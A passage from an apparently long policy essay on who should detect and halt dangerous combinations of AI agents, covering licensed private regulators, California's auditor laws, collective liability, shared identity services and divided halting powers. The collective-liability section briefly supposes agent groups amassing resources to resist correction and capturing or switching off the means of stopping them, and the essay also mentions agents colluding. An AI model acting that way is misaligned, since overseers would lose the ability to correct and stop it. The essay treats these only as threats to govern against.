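Hadfield and Clark think private companies could do much of the regulating, under government control. The government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which banks approve fraudulent transactions. It would then license private regulators that could show they achieve it. Each bank would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would audit them and could withdraw their licences.

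Competing private regulators would have a reason to invent monitoring tools, which could reduce the technical deficit. Hadfield and Clark imagine software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and checks the performance of its AI systems. Elected governments would still choose the goals, which addresses the democratic deficit. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, which would suit agents that trade across borders. If it served many deployers, it could compare their records in confidence and notice combinations of agents that no single deployer could see.

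The right outcome would be difficult to set because, unlike fraudulent transactions, capabilities that nobody has thought of can't be counted. The government could test the private regulators themselves by secretly staging combinations of harmless agents that imitate dangerous ones, and renew a regulator's licence only if it found enough of them. These tests would still favour dangers that somebody had imagined, but they would measure detection directly.

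The other difficulty is that firms choose and pay their own regulator, so they may prefer a lenient one. OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of model use when METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This shows how an investigator can depend on the company it investigates, though not that METR's findings were biased. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market, argues that the right incentives could keep private regulators vigilant, such as a steady government fee that is withheld when they miss something they should have caught. The paper also says existing institutions might simply divide the market among themselves. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate, which matters when weighing the proposal.

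California is about to try something similar. Laws signed in September 2026 create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models, and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is due to certify verifiers by 2028. Supporters compare them to accounting firms. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists three states that have taken a first step towards such audits.

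But Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require firms to take part. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract firms that were already careful. A verifier assessing one company's system also has no particular reason to examine what that system could do together with an agent built by someone else.

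### Collective liability and the danger of capture

If no single firm is at fault, a court might hold the whole group liable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law already holds a company liable as one entity, even when many employees contributed to the harm. They suggest creating equivalent legal and technical structures for groups of agents. The idea draws on the work of the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the view that a corporation or a state is itself an agent with goals. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed him about swarms.

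The comparison works best for agents that cooperate for months and share their earnings. A company has assets, directors and an entry in a public register. The group that switched on the circuit existed for a few seconds and owned nothing, so the electrician would gain little by winning a case against it. A marketplace could charge every agent a small entry fee and compensate victims like the electrician from the fund. But careful deployers would then help pay for harm caused by careless ones, and the fee alone wouldn't help anyone find the next dangerous group.

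Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how much power and computing any agent, owner or group can accumulate. They worry that a successful group could outcompete everyone else and use its resources to resist correction. Reid and colleagues describe how more capable agents could negotiate better deals, then spend the earnings on computing power that makes them more capable still. Reputation can build up in the same way, because a well-known agent attracts more customers and therefore more ratings. A market could respond with taxes, ceilings or resets. These are easier to apply to reputation scores, which the market's own software records, than to wealth that an owner can spread across several accounts.

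Almost all of these measures need some central infrastructure, such as a directory of identities, a store of logs or a switch that halts trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this exposes their own design to capture. A dominant platform might refuse identities to a competitor's agents, and a government might cut off a critic's agents. Capture by the agents themselves is more speculative but would be worse, because they could switch off the means of stopping them. Tomašev and colleagues call for accountable and incorruptible governors but leave open how to get them.

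### Jobs that nobody has

Some of the necessary work isn't the job of any existing candidate. Reid and colleagues conclude that most of the components of shared governance exist, often as published standards, but that nobody has assembled them into services that agents built by strangers can rely on.

Identity is one example. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. Websites once had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections. Let's Encrypt solved it by issuing certificates automatically and for free, and almost the whole web came to use certificates. No organisation has the funding and authority to do the same for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might do it with government money. That body would also need a way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Systems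 without a central provider usually rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Arrangements for halting emergent capabilities have a similar gap. Financial exchanges have circuit breakers, registries can restore earlier versions of software, and emergency response teams coordinate defences against cyberattacks. But the operators of agent marketplaces, registries and identity services have no forum to organise a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's honest business. A law could fairly easily reduce that uncertainty by protecting operators that order a short halt in good faith and publish their reasons afterwards.

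No one is responsible for the central task of watching a whole population of agents for growing capabilities, either. Reid and colleagues describe methods that could work with partial information from many companies, but these methods are at an early stage, and nobody has settled what kind of institution would run them.

Until such institutions exist, companies can cooperate voluntarily. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. An agent would connect to shared services such as an identity registry, look for other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. It could refuse to deal with the rest. Companies could also warn each other about dangerous patterns they see.

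If 80% of agents joined a voluntary scheme and groups of three formed at random, about 51% of groups would contain only participants, 48% would be mixed, and fewer than 1% would contain only outsiders. Participants could then eliminate the mixed groups by refusing to deal with outsiders, which would be a large benefit. But groups don't form at random, and the owners who stay outside will include those with something to hide, who can still combine their agents with one another.

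In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) turns the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what keeps societies going into a checklist of 64 institutional functions. OpenClaw and the sites around it had at most 19% of them, or about 12, with no coordination between them. Ruan also argues that full compliance with five official frameworks, including the EU AI Act, would leave important gaps.

The exact score depends on whether agents need the same institutions as people, which is doubtful because the checklist includes kinship. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, also promotes its own system for governing agents. The argument about timing is stronger. Ruan, like Reid and colleagues, argues that shared institutions will be easier to build now than after millions of agents have settled into habits that depend on not having them.

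### Dividing the powers

Baronchelli gives a different reason why making each deployer responsible for its own agent isn't enough. Thomas Hobbes wrote that a bargain struck by a representative binds the person who authorised it, and the same can be true of a bargain struck by an AI agent. But when thousands of agents trade, they also produce going prices and standard terms that no person authorised, so nobody answers for them. An emergent capability raises the same difficulty when every firm approved its own agent's part but nobody approved the combination.

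Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli, as mentioned earlier, would rather divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do.

Bariach and Law also start from Hobbes but put more emphasis on the shared environment. A group of well-behaved agents can still behave badly, and any environment will include some agents that are badly designed or deliberately harmful. They therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents meet as in the training of each model, so that the environment can withstand bad actors. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that if nothing changes, an unplanned agent economy will arise with few barriers between it and the human economy.

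*Institutional AI* (2026) offers a more specific design, a "governance graph" that sets out norms, monitoring, rewards, penalties and the roles of those who enforce them. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which public rules sharply reduced collusion between agents, suggests that this approach can change behaviour. However, collusion is a known offence, and it is much harder to write a rule against a capability that nobody expects.

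The arguments for a governed environment and for divided powers are compatible, because somebody has to enforce the environment's rules and it is safer if no single body controls everything. One possible division would let deployers and operators immediately pause whatever they run, but only briefly. Licensed private regulators would search for dangerous combinations across their clients. A public supervisor would combine the records, and could lengthen a pause and apply it to every provider involved. A separate tribunal would hear appeals from businesses that had lost money.

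If the powers to detect and halt are divided, each party might wait for another to act. The 2010 flash crash showed what can happen when each exchange controls only its own part of a market. The rules would therefore have to name one party for each action and let it order a short pause without anyone's consent. Divided powers would probably still be slower than a single authority with a master switch, but the delay seems acceptable for a system that is harder to capture. Harms that unfold in seconds may be an exception, and for those the first pause would have to be automatic.

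### Would strict duties backfire?

Strict rules could drive agents away from the places that apply them. An owner who dislikes one marketplace's admission rules can use another registry or publish an Agent Card on its own website. If honest agents left too, the supervisor would lose sight of ordinary trade as well as dangerous activity. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens, but these would take years and need a way to verify compliance.

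However, most agents that move would still need something from the governed economy, such as customers, bank accounts or access to a building. If the firms that control these things were allowed to deal only with registered agents, an unregistered agent would gain little by moving. In the switchboard accident, the access codes and the switchboard both belonged to identifiable firms that a regulator could impose rules on. The objection is much stronger for agents that need no one's permission, such as a group that shares hacking techniques and attacks systems from outside. Duties on marketplaces would do little to stop such a group, so stopping it would depend on targets improving their security and model providers refusing the work.

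Strict duties could also entrench the largest platforms. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year, whatever the platform's size. A platform with 100 million transactions a year pays one cent per transaction, while a newcomer with 100,000 pays $10. The newcomer may have to close or join the larger platform, which would then control even more of the market and become a more valuable target for capture.

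It would make more sense to base duties on what the agents can do than to exempt small firms, which is the usual way to spare them the burden of regulation. A dangerous combination may need only two agents, so it could form in an exempt marketplace. A small marketplace for translation might only have to identify owners and keep records, while one of the same size that offered remote control of electrical equipment would need gateways and joint tests. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules that don't overburden smaller innovators. Publicly funded identity and testing services would also help, because newcomers wouldn't have to build their own.

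No candidate passes all four tests alone. Deployers and operators can act fastest but see only part of what is happening, and the public supervisor could have the widest reach but would usually get its information late.

| Candidate | Can it see the combination? | Can it stop it? | Does it gain or lose by acting? | Can anyone hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Only its own agent's part | Its own agent, at once | Avoids paying for harm, but may lose business to careless competitors | Usually, if it is an identifiable firm |
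| Model provider | Steps that use its models, if it inspects customers' text | Agents on its models, until they switch | Loses customers, but protects its reputation | Partly, under laws on the largest models |
| Marketplace operator | Activity within its service | Activity within its service | Loses fees, unless the law makes it liable | Yes, but an open marketplace has no operator |
| Registry operator | Listings and searches | No, it can only remove listings | Little either way | Barely, under present law |
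| Payment network | Who pays whom, but not why | Payments, but not free services | Loses fees on blocked payments | Card networks yes, blockchain services less so |
| Public supervisor | Potentially all of it, but usually late | By order, within its own country | Loses no fees, but takes the blame for mistakes | Yes, through courts and elected governments |
| Insurer | Claims, and whatever its customers disclose | Only by refusing or cancelling cover | Gains by preventing claims | Yes, through financial regulators |
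| Licensed private regulator | Activity across its own clients | Only with powers that a government grants | Gains if its pay rewards vigilance, but may lose clients by being strict | Yes, if the government audits it and can withdraw its licence |
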